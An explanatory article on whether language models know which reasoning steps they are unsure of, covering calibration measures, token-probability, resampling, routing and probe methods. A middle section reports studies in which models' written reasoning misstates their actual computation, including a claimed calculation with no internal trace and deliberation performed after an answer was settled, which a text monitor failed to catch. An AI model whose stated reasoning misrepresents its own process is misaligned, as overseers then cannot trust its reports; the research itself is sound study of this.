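# Can language models tell which steps of their own reasoning they are unsure about?

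## What it means for a model to be unsure of a step

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On problems that take several inferences, such models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Most research on how sure a model is of its output attaches a single number to the final answer. But a chain of thought can contain one bad calculation among many good ones, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that measuring confidence only on the final answer misses such mistakes entirely. The study of step-level uncertainty covers how sure a model is of each step in its reasoning, and whether it is less sure of the steps that are wrong.

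A small problem will serve as the example. In 1900 a clinic gave out 12 doses of a medicine every day in January, February and March. The doses came in boxes of 100. How many boxes did the clinic need? A model might write:

1. January and March have 31 days each, which makes 62 days.
2. 1900 is divisible by 4, so it was a leap year and February had 29 days.
3. The three months had 62 + 29 = 91 days.
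4. At 12 doses a day, the clinic gave out 91 × 12 = 1,092 doses.
5. 1,092 ÷ 100 = 10.92, so the clinic needed 11 boxes.

Each numbered line is a step, and step 2 is the doubtful one. Most years divisible by 4 are leap years, but in the Gregorian calendar a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so February 1900 had 28 days. The problem and steps 1 and 2 together form a prefix, which is all the text the model has when it begins step 3. A rollout is a continuation the model generates from a prefix, or a complete attempt it generates from the problem alone. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so ten rollouts from one prefix can all differ, and in some of them the model may go back and correct the leap-year mistake.

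Knowing which step is in doubt makes an answer easier to check. Someone who learns that the model is 80% sure of "11 boxes" has five lines to go through, whereas someone who learns that the leap year is shaky has one fact to look up. Knowing the doubtful step can also help a model revise its own work. In *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics problems and on questions that combine several facts. Feedback on individual steps raised the success rate of self-correction by up to 13.5% over feedback on the answer alone. However, the researchers built their step scores from sampled solutions whose final answers they knew to be correct, so the result leaves open whether a model can locate its doubtful steps unaided.

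### Three meanings of confidence in a step

Suppose the model reports 90% confidence in step 3, which says that the three months had 91 days. The 90% could be its confidence that the step is true, that the step follows from the earlier ones, or that the solution will still end correctly from here. The step is false, because the months had 90 days. It does follow from the earlier steps, because 62 and 29 make 91. The solution will also very likely end correctly, because the clinic's actual total of 1,080 doses fills 10 boxes and part of an eleventh, as does the total based on 91 days.

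Whether a false step is harmless depends on the question. If each box held 90 doses, the clinic would have needed exactly 12 boxes, and the same false step would lead to 13. A step can also be true but rest on bad reasoning. "1900 ends in two zeros, so it was not a leap year" reaches the right conclusion by a rule that fails for 2000. The table compares these cases, assuming the model continues without revisiting earlier steps.

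| Step | True? | Follows? | Right answer with boxes of 100? | Right answer with boxes of 90? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 is divisible by 4, so February had 29 days | No | No | Yes | No |
| The three months had 62 + 29 = 91 days | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1900 ends in two zeros, so February had 28 days | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Researchers have not agreed on which of these meanings to use. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as an error if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what comes before it, and counts every later step as an error too. The label therefore applies to the whole prefix up to that step, so the clinic solution is wrong from step 2 onward even though 11 boxes is the right answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead defines a step's quality as the prefix success probability, which is the chance of reaching a correct final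 answer given the problem and the steps so far. If the boxes held 100 each, the same prefix would score close to 1.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that both definitions occur in work on process reward models, which are models trained to score each step of a solution. They use the correctness of the step itself and work only with the position of the first error, because they consider "correct" ambiguous after it. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, also judge the steps after the first error. They link each step to its premises, the earlier steps it needs. A step with its own miscalculation or logical slip is a native error, and a valid step that rests on a wrong premise is an accumulation error. By these definitions, step 2 is a native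 error and the three steps after it are accumulation errors, including step 5, whose conclusion happens to be true. Under the annotation rules of *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, a later step that merely restates an earlier mistake can count as correct, but one that uses the mistake to reason further counts as wrong.

Two methods for finding bad steps can therefore get very different scores on the same solutions without either being the better method. The choice of meaning matters a good deal when a model recovers from its own mistake, because a label based on the final answer marks the mistake as a good step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) guards against this by instructing its judge to assess whether the step itself is correct, even if the later reasoning reaches the right answer.

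### Stated confidence, internal signals and outside judges

A stated confidence is what the model writes about its own step, either as a number ("60% sure that 1900 was a leap year") or in words such as "I think" or "clearly". An internal signal is a measure of doubt that a researcher computes from the model's workings or behaviour. Examples are the probability the model gave to the tokens of step 2, the share of rollouts from step 1 that arrive at 29 days, and a pattern in the model's activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text).

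A second model that reads the solution and marks step 2 as suspect provides neither of these. Its judgment is evidence about the step, possibly very good evidence, but it doesn't show whether the first model had any information about its own mistake. The second model may just be more accurate about the calendar.

Internal signals also need careful interpretation, because a model's certainty in producing a step is different from the step's reliability. Liu and colleagues note that a model can give high probability to a flawed step and low probability to a correct one that takes an unusual route. The clinic example shows how easily the first can happen, since the false conclusion "so it was a leap year" is a very natural continuation of "1900 is divisible by 4".

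The signals also don't agree with one another. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to rate how decisively each step was worded, then compared the ratings with three internal signals from the same chains of thought. Across steps, decisiveness correlated moderately with a signal based on token probabilities (rank correlation 0.445). It correlated only weakly with a signal that also used the network's hidden states, or activations (0.210), and with one that resampled each step ten times and counted how often the new text was consistent with the original (0.163). It would be a mistake to treat a model's internal confidence as a single number that its wording either reflects or hides.

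### Written reasoning and the computation behind it

The steps a model writes may also differ from the steps by which it reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments that traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two paths in parallel, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method is valid and each line of the explanation is correct arithmetic, but the model had not carried the 1. A confidence level attached to the line "carry the 1" could still be a good guide to whether the line is correct, but it would not measure doubt at a corresponding step in the computation.

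The steps a model writes down do sometimes match its internal computation. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal features for the intermediate step that the model wrote down, the square root of 64. On the cosine of a large number, the model claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. The first finding is firmer because the method could have missed a calculation in the second case. Anthropic says that it captures only a fraction of the total computation, even on short prompts.

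Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied longer reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict its final answer at each point in the chain of thought. A second model, the monitor, tried to tell from the text alone whether the reasoning had settled on an answer. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly call for recall, the probes could identify the answer well before the monitor could. On one question, about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident from the start, but DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

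On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the text tracked the activations more closely. The researchers compared how fast the probe, which reads the activations, and the monitor, which reads the text, gained accuracy as the reasoning went on. A difference near zero means they gained accuracy at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so a gap remained for that model even on the harder questions.

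In the same experiments, written hesitation gave some indication of which answers were uncertain, but it was a poor guide to where in the reasoning the uncertainty arose, which is what matters for step-level doubt. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking appeared at a rate of 0.045 per step in DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU-Redux questions, compared with 0.020 in the answers where the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout. But when Boppana and colleagues tested whether these moments coincided with jumps in the probe's confidence, the results were inconsistent across models and datasets.

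Training can also make a model's reasoning sound less certain without lowering the confidence computed from its token probabilities. Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version fine-tuned on long reasoning texts. The fine-tuned model wrote more self-questioning and correction, and on graduate-level questions the average decisiveness of its wording was 0.463, down from 0.804 in the original. Its confidence computed from token probabilities was slightly higher, at 0.787 compared with 0.739.

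### Calibration and discrimination

To test any of these forms of confidence, a researcher needs a confidence score and a verdict of right or wrong for each step. The table below gives three invented sets of scores for ten steps from various solutions. Seven of the steps are right. The last three rows give the standard measures.

| Step | Verdict | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
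| 1 | Right | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 2 | Right | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 3 | Right | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 5 | Right | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 6 | Right | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 7 | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 8 | Right | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 9 | Right | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 10 | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Expected calibration error | | 0.08 | 0 | 0.29 |
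| AUROC | | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the steps that get 0.7, seven in ten should be right. Expected calibration error measures the departure from this. It sorts the steps into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the steps:

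ECE = Σ (steps in bin ÷ all steps) × |success rate in bin − average confidence in bin|

Under score A, six steps have a confidence of 0.9 and all are right, so confidence and accuracy differ by 0.1. The other four have a confidence of 0.3 and one of them is right, so the gap is 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the steps gives an error of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The error can depend on the choice of bins. For score C, it is 0.29 if confidences of 0.95 and 0.99 have separate bins and 0.28 if they share one.

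Discrimination is the ability of the scores to rank right steps above wrong ones, and it is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right item has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A tie counts as half a win, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) notes, so a constant score always has an AUROC of 0.5. The ten steps make 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one right and one wrong step. Score A ranks the right step higher in 18 of them and ties in 3, so its AUROC is 19.5 ÷ 21, or 0.93.

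The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, coded as 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. The score reflects both properties because it improves as the confidence on each step gets closer to the outcome.

Score B gives every step the average success rate, so it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the three wrong steps. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that calibration error can mislead in this way when researchers report it alone, and *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs it with AUROC for the same reason. The danger is greater for steps than for whole answers, because a competent solution has few wrong steps. If 97 steps in 100 are right, a model can write "97% sure" after every step and look well calibrated.

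Score C has the opposite defect. It ranks every right step above every wrong one, but it gives the wrong steps a confidence of 0.95. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which AUROC is perfect although no confidence exceeds 0.001. C's Brier score is even worse than that of the useless B. Yet someone who knew how this model's scores usually run could find all three errors with C by checking every step below 0.99. A reader can use discrimination to choose which step to check, but also needs calibration to decide whether the doubt is large enough to justify the trouble.

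When researchers pool steps from many problems, a model can get a high AUROC just by giving lower confidence to steps from harder problems. Suppose five of the ten steps came from an easy problem and were all right, and five came from a hard one with three wrong. A model that gave 0.95 to every step of the easy problem and 0.6 to every step of the hard one would reach an AUROC of 0.86, even though its scores wouldn't show which steps of the hard problem were wrong.

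All these measures also depend on what the verdict on a step means. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, computed a confidence from token probabilities at each step of a model's solutions to school arithmetic problems. Zhao had no verdicts on individual steps, and so scored the confidence at each step by whether the final answer was correct. The calibration error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth, which Zhao presents as calibration for eventual success, not for the correctness of the step. In the clinic solution with boxes of 100, high confidence at step 2 would be scored as justified because the final answer is correct.

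Developers seldom publish calibration figures even for final answers, which are easy to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

The clinic solution came in numbered lines, but long reasoning rarely does. Models start a calculation, abandon it, and return to it a page later. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) call the definition of a reasoning step "a non-trivial problem" and observe that it varies with the model, the task and the research aim. Most studies start a new step at every blank line, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026).

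Splitting reasoning into steps at blank lines works better than one might expect. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) sorted passages of reasoning by the kind of mental process they contained and found that 82.2% of paragraphs contained exactly one kind. Splitting at sentences instead made the units more likely to contain only one kind, but in a sample of 100 chains it raised the average number of units per chain from 111.7 to 182.3. A model that scores its confidence in each unit would therefore give about 110 or 180 scores for the same reasoning, depending on how it is split.

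A language model can also make the cuts. *StepWiser* (2025) gives the model written rules that each chunk should serve a single purpose and that a new chunk should begin when the purpose changes. *Reasoning Jury* rejected using a general-purpose model to segment finished reasoning, because the cuts differ from one sample to the next and the model may alter the text as it copies it.

The choice of what counts as one step affects what a score can show. Step 2 of the clinic solution makes three claims: that 4 divides 1900, that 1900 was therefore a leap year, and that February had 29 days. The first is true, the second is the mistake, and the third follows from the second. One score for the whole line cannot show which claim is in doubt. Scoring each claim separately would let the reader see this, but would give them three times as many numbers to look through.

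How solutions are divided into steps also affects research results. Zhao's main test was to sample five answers at each prefix and check whether their spread shrank or stayed the same at every step. Solutions that passed were right more often. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, repeated the study but split solutions at blank lines, whereas Zhao had first looked for markers such as "Step 1:". The main finding held up, but fewer solutions passed with the same model. On the arithmetic problems 56.3% passed, compared with 68.1% in Zhao's study, and on harder mathematics 14.6% passed, compared with 27.0%. Cochran considers the gap consistent with a change in the number of steps, though the repeat study also sampled its solutions at a higher temperature (0.7 against 0.1), which makes the output more random. Cochran also had to exclude solutions in which fewer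 than two steps yielded a readable answer, which removed between 0% and 14% of solutions, depending on the model and problem set.

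## Estimating step confidence from token probabilities and repeated samples

Before writing each token, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The more the probability is concentrated on one token, the more confident the model is about how the text should continue. Researchers with access to these probabilities can combine them into a confidence score for each step with almost no extra computation. When the probabilities are unavailable, as with many closed models, researchers can have the model write the step or the whole solution several times and measure how much the attempts agree.

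### From token probabilities to a step score

DeepConf, a method that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented in *Deep Think with Confidence*, looks at the k likeliest candidates for each token. The token's confidence is the average of their log-probabilities with the sign reversed:

C = −(1/k) × (log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₖ)

The formula gives a high confidence when the model is sure of one candidate, because the other candidates then have very low probabilities, which raise the result. With k = 3 and natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a confidence of 3.1, whereas 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.1. A step's score is the average confidence of its tokens, so a step of four tokens, three with a confidence of 3.1 and one with 1.1, scores 2.6.

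This average can hide the one token that matters. Most of the tokens in "1900 is divisible by 4, so February had 29 days" are easy to predict from grammar or from the problem, and the only real question is whether the number is 28 or 29. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) therefore averages only the least probable 10% of tokens. *CER* (Razghandi, Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) uses only the result of each step, which is a number in mathematics and a proper noun in factual questions, and multiplies the probabilities of the result's tokens. If a model writes "1,092" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the step gets a confidence of 0.72.

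Razghandi and colleagues used these scores to weight a vote among ten solutions to each question, with later steps counting for more. They tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of five datasets. The largest gains over the best competing method were 7.4 percentage points in mathematics (OLMo-2-7B on MathQA, from 52.0% to 59.4%) and 5.8 points on factual questions. Weights based on every intermediate result worked better than weights based on the final result alone, so the probabilities at earlier steps carried some additional information.

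### Why a false step can score high and a true one low

Liu and colleagues point out that a false step can get high probabilities if it follows a common misconception or a familiar pattern of words. For example, people often state the leap-year rule without its exception for century years, so a model's training data may contain many instances of "divisible by 4, so it was a leap year".

A true step can score low because it is one of many sensible ways to continue. For example, a solution to the clinic problem could begin by noting that 1 April is the 91st day of an ordinary year, so 90 days come before it. This is correct, but few solutions start there, so the opening words would have a low probability. The model also splits probability among different wordings of the same fact. A model that always gives February 28 days may still divide the probability between "28 days" and "only 28 days".

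A mistake can also make later steps look more certain than they should. Once "29 days" is in the text, 62 + 29 = 91 is simple arithmetic, and the model will give 91 a probability close to 1. That probability is good evidence that the addition is correct, but not that the three months had 91 days.

In *TokUR*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish uncertainty caused by gaps in what the model has learned from uncertainty that exists because a text can continue in several ways. They make small random changes to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to produce several slightly different copies. If every copy divides its probability equally between "28" and "only", the copies agree, and the uncertainty is just about wording. If half the copies strongly favour "28" and the other half "29", the model's training has not settled which number is correct.

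Entropy is 0 when one candidate is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely. Zhang and colleagues average the copies' probabilities, take the entropy of the result, and subtract the average entropy of the individual copies. If every copy rates two candidates equally likely, the difference is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. If half the copies give one candidate 0.99 and the other half give the other candidate 0.99, the difference is 0.69 − 0.06, or about 0.6. On three mathematics benchmarks, this difference identified wrong solutions better than conventional confidence measures did. However, the researchers added it up over all the tokens of a solution, so they tested it on whole solutions, not individual steps.

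### Low confidence as a sign of error

Most tests of token confidence measure whether it can pick out good solutions. Fu and colleagues average token confidence over a sliding window of up to 2,048 tokens, which can hold many steps, so they do not score individual steps. They rate a chain of thought by its least confident windows or by its last 2,048 tokens. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, a plain vote among 512 chains from GPT-OSS-120B was right 97.0% of the time. Keeping only the 10% of chains with the most confident endings, and weighting their votes by confidence, raised this to 99.9%. Another version, which stops a chain as soon as a window's confidence falls below a threshold, used 84.7% fewer tokens than the plain vote on the same problems and was slightly more accurate.

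The gains were uneven. On another competition, HMMT 2025, the filter that had worked well on AIME lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to high confidence in wrong solutions, which they call a key limitation. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested similar scores with only 128 chains per question. The scores barely changed the vote, except when the filter kept only the top 10% of chains. That filter did less well than in the tests by Fu and colleagues, and the paper attributes this to the smaller number of chains left to vote, about 13 instead of about 51.

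In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether confidence scores measure anything beyond length. Mallappa sampled 16 chains for each of 500 problems from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and compared right and wrong chains for the same problem. On competition problems (MATH500), the confidence of the weakest window had an AUROC of 0.585, while preferring shorter chains had an AUROC of 0.715. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the confidence score was at chance, with an AUROC of 0.486 on MATH500 and 0.520 on school arithmetic (GSM8K).

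Part of the reason is that confidence drifts slowly up and down along a chain, so a longer chain is likely to have a lower lowest point. When Mallappa followed single chains from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens on the competition problems, confidence in the lowest window fell by 0.74. Shuffling the same tokens, which removes the slow drift, reduced the drop to 0.15. The study doesn't refute Fu and colleagues, because it covers one small model and they report their gains for larger models on harder problems. But it means a confidence score should predict errors better than chain length does before anyone credits it with detecting them.

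Even a real drop in confidence may not occur at the mistaken step. Fu and colleagues observe that confidence drops sharply around words such as "wait" and "however", and say that these moments lead to later errors. Mallappa found the same drop on the competition problems, where confidence fell to about 1.3 standard deviations below the chain's average and recovered over about 50 tokens. But the drop had the same shape in right and wrong chains. In the clinic solution, the least confident passage might well be "Wait, 1900 was a century year", which comes after the mistake and begins to correct it.

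### Following confidence along a chain

A low score at one step tends to disappear when a method averages over a long solution. Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, deal with this by carrying a running score from step to step:

pᵢ = δqᵢ + (1 − δ)pᵢ₋₁

Here qᵢ is the confidence of step i by itself, pᵢ is the running score, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the newest step counts. To compute qᵢ, the researchers average the probabilities of those tokens that have a strong link to the previous step, according to a measure of attention between the two. The running score starts at p₁ = q₁. With δ = 0.5, a clinic solution with one doubtful step might look like this:

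| Step | Its own confidence, q | Running score, p |
|---|---|---|
| 1. January and March have 62 days | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2. February had 29 days | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 3. The three months had 91 days | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 4. The clinic gave out 1,092 doses | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 5. The clinic needed 11 boxes | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The doubt from step 2 lowers the running score at step 3, as it should if step 3 depends on step 2. But its effect halves with every further step, whether or not the model has resolved the doubt. By step 5 the running score is 0.87, higher than the plain average of 0.80. With a smaller δ, earlier steps affect the running score for longer. For finding the doubtful step, q is more useful than p, because p combines each step's score with those of earlier steps.

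Mao and Venkat tested only the last value of p, which they used as the confidence in the final answer. With Qwen3-8B on mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, this value had an expected calibration error of 0.036, compared with 0.140 for the average token probability and 0.101 for the best competing method. With Gemma3-12B on cause-and-effect questions, another method had a slightly lower error (0.101 against 0.110). Values of δ between 0.2 and 0.6 usually worked best.

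The way confidence develops over a solution may be informative even if no single value is. In *Confidence over Time*, Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026) averaged the token probabilities in each step and searched for patterns that separate right from wrong solutions. They wrote the patterns in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a quantity changes over time. A simple pattern is "confidence stays above 0.8 from the third step to the sixth". The patterns of wrong solutions were much more similar across four datasets than those of right solutions.

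This made the failure patterns easier to reuse. The researchers took patterns from a broad reasoning benchmark and applied them to questions about cause and effect, using Qwen3-8B. The calibration error was 0.258 with both kinds of pattern and 0.084 with failure patterns alone. It fell to 0.035 with patterns learned on the new task itself and settings adapted to each question. The scores were much weaker at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a best AUROC of 0.617 in a test of how many patterns to use.

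### Repeating a step from the same prefix

Resampling tests a step more directly. To check step 2 of the clinic solution, a researcher can give the model the problem and step 1, let it continue ten times, and count how many continuations say that February had 29 days. If eight do and two say 28, the agreement is 0.8. The continuations have to be compared by what they claim rather than how they word it, which usually takes a second model to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The comparison also has to be of the step rather than the final answer, because with boxes of 100, all ten continuations could end at 11 boxes while disagreeing about February.

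The choice of prefix also affects the estimate. If the ten continuations start after step 2, nearly all of them will arrive at 91 days, and step 3 will look reliable. The disagreement shows up only when the continuations start before step 2, so that the model writes that step again.

Ten samples give a rough estimate. If the model would reject a step a quarter of the time, all ten samples would still support it in about 6% of cases. The method also takes a lot of computation because each step needs its own samples, so a chain of 110 paragraphs would need 1,100. Of the signals Gani and colleagues compared, a resampling measure of this kind was the least related to how decisively the model had worded its steps.

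Sampling whole solutions takes less compute, because one set of samples serves every step. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (Zhang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) joins the sampled solutions into a graph, merges steps that mean the same, and gives more confidence to answers that many shared steps lead to. With Gemma-2-9B on the MATH500 competition problems, this had an AUROC of 0.815 for final answers, compared with 0.753 for counting how many solutions gave each answer, which suggests that agreement on intermediate steps adds useful information.

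### Comparing steps with correct solutions

Liu and colleagues' method, Stepwise Confidence Attribution, scores individual steps. It samples 20 solutions to a problem and gives high confidence to steps that resemble those in solutions with a correct final answer. It uses only the text of the solutions, so it also works for closed models.

In the simple version, the researchers score how well a step matches each step of a correct solution, using either a small language model that judges whether one sentence implies another or a measure of similarity in meaning. They take the highest score (or the average) for each correct solution, then average across solutions. In the version of the clinic problem with boxes of 90, most correct solutions would contain a match for "February had 28 days" but not for "February had 29 days."

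The graph version also accounts for how steps depend on one another. It represents a solution as a graph, with intermediate results as points and the operations between them as links. For each solution, Liu and colleagues find the largest part it shares with each correct solution. They then train a small neural network on 2,000 graphs to predict which steps belong to the shared part. The trained network can score a new solution without information about whether its answer is correct.

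The researchers tested both versions on school arithmetic, competition mathematics and MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4o labeled each step as correct or incorrect. The graph version had the highest AUROC in seven of nine model-dataset combinations, with values from 0.58 to 0.81. The table gives the MoreHopQA results for all steps and, separately, with only the first error in each solution counted as a wrong step.

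| Score (AUROC) | Llama-3.1-8B, all steps | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, all steps | Phi-4-Reasoning, all steps | Llama, first error | DeepSeek, first error | Phi-4, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Token entropy | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Simple version, best match | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
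| Graph version | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

In the first row, a wrong step from DeepSeek had a higher average log-probability than a right one in about three pairs out of four. Steps that build on an earlier mistake may explain part of this, since they can be both wrong and easy to predict. When only first errors count, the AUROC returns almost to 0.5 for Llama and Phi-4 but stays at 0.30 for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's result must also have another cause. Token entropy did better, and for Phi-4's first errors it matched the graph version.

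Checks against human judgment support the general result. A person identified the wrong step in 50 incorrect solutions from each of two models, and that step had the graph version's lowest score in 40 of the DeepSeek solutions and 30 of the Phi-4 solutions. On PRM800K, a collection of GPT-4 solutions with human verdicts on each step, the best simple version reached an AUROC of 0.82 and the graph version 0.66. The scores still can't be read directly as probabilities, since the graph version's calibration error ranged from 0.18 to 0.41 in the main tests.

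The researchers measured the gain of up to 13.5% in self-correction on MoreHopQA questions that a model had first answered wrongly. They told the model in both conditions that its answer was wrong, and in one condition they also listed the low-confidence steps and told it not to follow them. An assistant in ordinary use would have no such warning.

Liu and colleagues also tried to do without correct answers. They built the consensus either from all the sampled solutions or from those that agreed with the most common answer. These are the results for the graph version on MoreHopQA:

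| Solutions that form the consensus | Llama | DeepSeek | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a correct answer | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Those with the most common answer | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| All | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Using the most common answer in place of the correct one worked nearly as well for DeepSeek and Phi-4, but much worse for Llama. The solutions chosen by majority overlapped with the correct ones by about 80% for Phi-4 but only 28% for Llama. The method can therefore work without labels, but mainly for models that are usually right.

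### Handing doubtful steps to a larger model

A step score can be useful even if it doesn't locate errors exactly. *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses one to decide whether a small or a large model should write the next step. Its system, STEER, takes the model's highest logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) for each token and averages these over the step. In mathematics it counts only the tokens in mathematical expressions. It then fits two bell curves to the scores of steps from many solutions in progress, which sorts the steps into a confident and an unconfident group. The large model takes over after an unconfident step; otherwise the small model continues.

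| Models | Test | Small model alone | Large model alone | STEER | Computation saved against large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3, 4B and 12B | MATH500 | 73.4% | 84.4% | 85.8% | 23% |
| Gemma3, 4B and 12B | AIME | 10.8% | 17.5% | 15.8% | 9% |
| Gemma3, 4B and 12B | Average of three tests outside mathematics | 47.8% | 63.4% | 58.0% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | MATH500 | 73.0% | 79.6% | 79.6% | 30% |
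| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | AIME | 6.7% | 8.3% | 10.0% | 48% |

In mathematics, STEER mostly kept the large model's accuracy with less computation. Outside mathematics, using less computation lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. The 20% higher accuracy that Lee and colleagues report on AIME is a relative increase from 8.3% to 10.0%, or two more correct answers out of 120. They also chose each method's threshold by its best result, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

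STEER used the large model more often for harder problems and in solutions that turned out wrong, so the score did reflect difficulty. That is enough for saving computation, because sending a few sound steps to the large model along with the faulty one loses only a little efficiency. But a reader directed to the wrong step may miss the error altogether.

### When every sample contains the same mistake

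Low confidence in a step, or disagreement between samples, shows that the model had alternatives to what it wrote, so that step is a good one to check first. High confidence and agreement show only that the model writes the step reliably. Suppose the model learned the leap-year rule without the exception for century years. The tokens of step 2 will then have high probabilities, all ten continuations will give February 29 days, and the consensus of 20 solutions will be the same. If one solution did apply the exception, a consensus-based method would flag that step as suspicious.

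Liu and colleagues say they use only correct solutions because a consensus of all solutions can't distinguish sound reasoning from an error that most of them share. More samples would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of how often the model makes that error.

Mallappa's data show how often the majority can be wrong, at least for a small model. On school arithmetic, at least one of the 16 chains reached the right answer for 98.0% of the 300 problems, but the majority was right for only 91.0%, so correct chains were outvoted on 21 problems. On 15 of the 200 competition problems, none of the 16 chains was right, so no way of choosing among them could have helped. Finding a mistake that the model makes every time requires information from outside its samples, such as a calendar for 1900.

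## Reading doubt from a model's internal activations

A model's activations might contain signs of a mistake that its token probabilities and samples don't show. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, computes 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 36 layers. Nobody can interpret these numbers by eye, so researchers train a probe to predict from them whether a step or an answer is right.

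### How to build and test a probe

Researchers usually take the hidden state at the last token of a step, when the model has processed the whole step, or average the states over all the step's tokens. Taking the state at the end of the previous step would test whether a mistake is predictable before the model makes it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), which traces how internal features contribute to a step, compared the end of the previous step with the end of the current one and used the current one in its main experiments.

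Each example also needs a label, which can be a judge's verdict on the step, the correctness of the final answer, or the share of rollouts from that point that reach the correct answer. These labels can differ, as they do for the leap-year step, so the choice of label determines what the probe learns to predict.

The simplest probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total to a probability:

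p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

If the hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.5 and −1.2 and a constant of 0.2, the total would be 1 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 2.4 and the probability 0.92. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to fit the labels and leaves the language model unchanged.

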